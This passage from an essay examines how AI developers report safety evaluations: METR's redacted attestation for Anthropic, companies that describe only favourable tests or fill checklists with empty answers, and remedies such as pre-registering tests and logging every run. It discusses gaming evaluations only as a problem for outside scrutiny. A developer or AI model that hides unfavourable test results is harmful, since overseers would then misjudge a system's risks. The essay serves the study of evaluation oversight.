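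ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk. He may be right, but Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the details, so outsiders can't tell which led to the redactions.

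METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An attestation is a poor substitute for publication in such cases, because readers get only one team's judgment and outsiders cannot offer a competing one. Readers would lose little by not seeing the answers if METR were only confirming that an auto-grader had accepted 17 of 20 correct ones.

### Formal compliance and favourable tests

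Critics can also object that a checklist encourages developers to treat reporting as a formality. A company could fill every field with an accurate but useless sentence, or describe its favourable tests in full and leave out the rest. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. They also note that AI companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and that similar problems might arise in safety testing.

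Selective reporting can mislead even if every published detail is true. If the invented model's true success rate were exactly 65%, it would still score 60% or less by chance on about 17% of tests with 100 new questions and one attempt at each. If the developer ran five such tests and published only the lowest score, the chance that this score would be 60% or less is:

1 − 0.83^5 ≈ 0.61

STREAM's main defence against empty answers is its concrete questions. Reed and colleagues tried these questions only on reports written before the standard, so their results cannot show how a developer would answer if it wanted to reveal as little as possible. The questions also don't protect against omitted tests, because scorers can only grade the tests that appear in the report.

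Registering the full list of tests and the planned analysis in advance would make it harder to drop a test or move a threshold. Social scientists already do this, and Gringras did it for the study of scaffolds. Developers have done it only partly, as when Anthropic published thresholds for individual biological benchmarks. A developer couldn't sensibly register its final prompt, because good elicitation means improving the prompt along the way, but it could register the test questions, the threshold and the rule for when to stop.

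A list of every test run, including abandoned ones, would expose selective reporting most directly. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, already promises a version of this for its own work. None of the reasons for secrecy gives developers a strong objection, since the list can give names, dates and reasons for leaving out a result without revealing questions or methods. Compiling it should also take little time if the testing software keeps a log.

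Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete. An embedded evaluator could compare it with the company's logs, and METR may have enough access at Anthropic to do so. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices.
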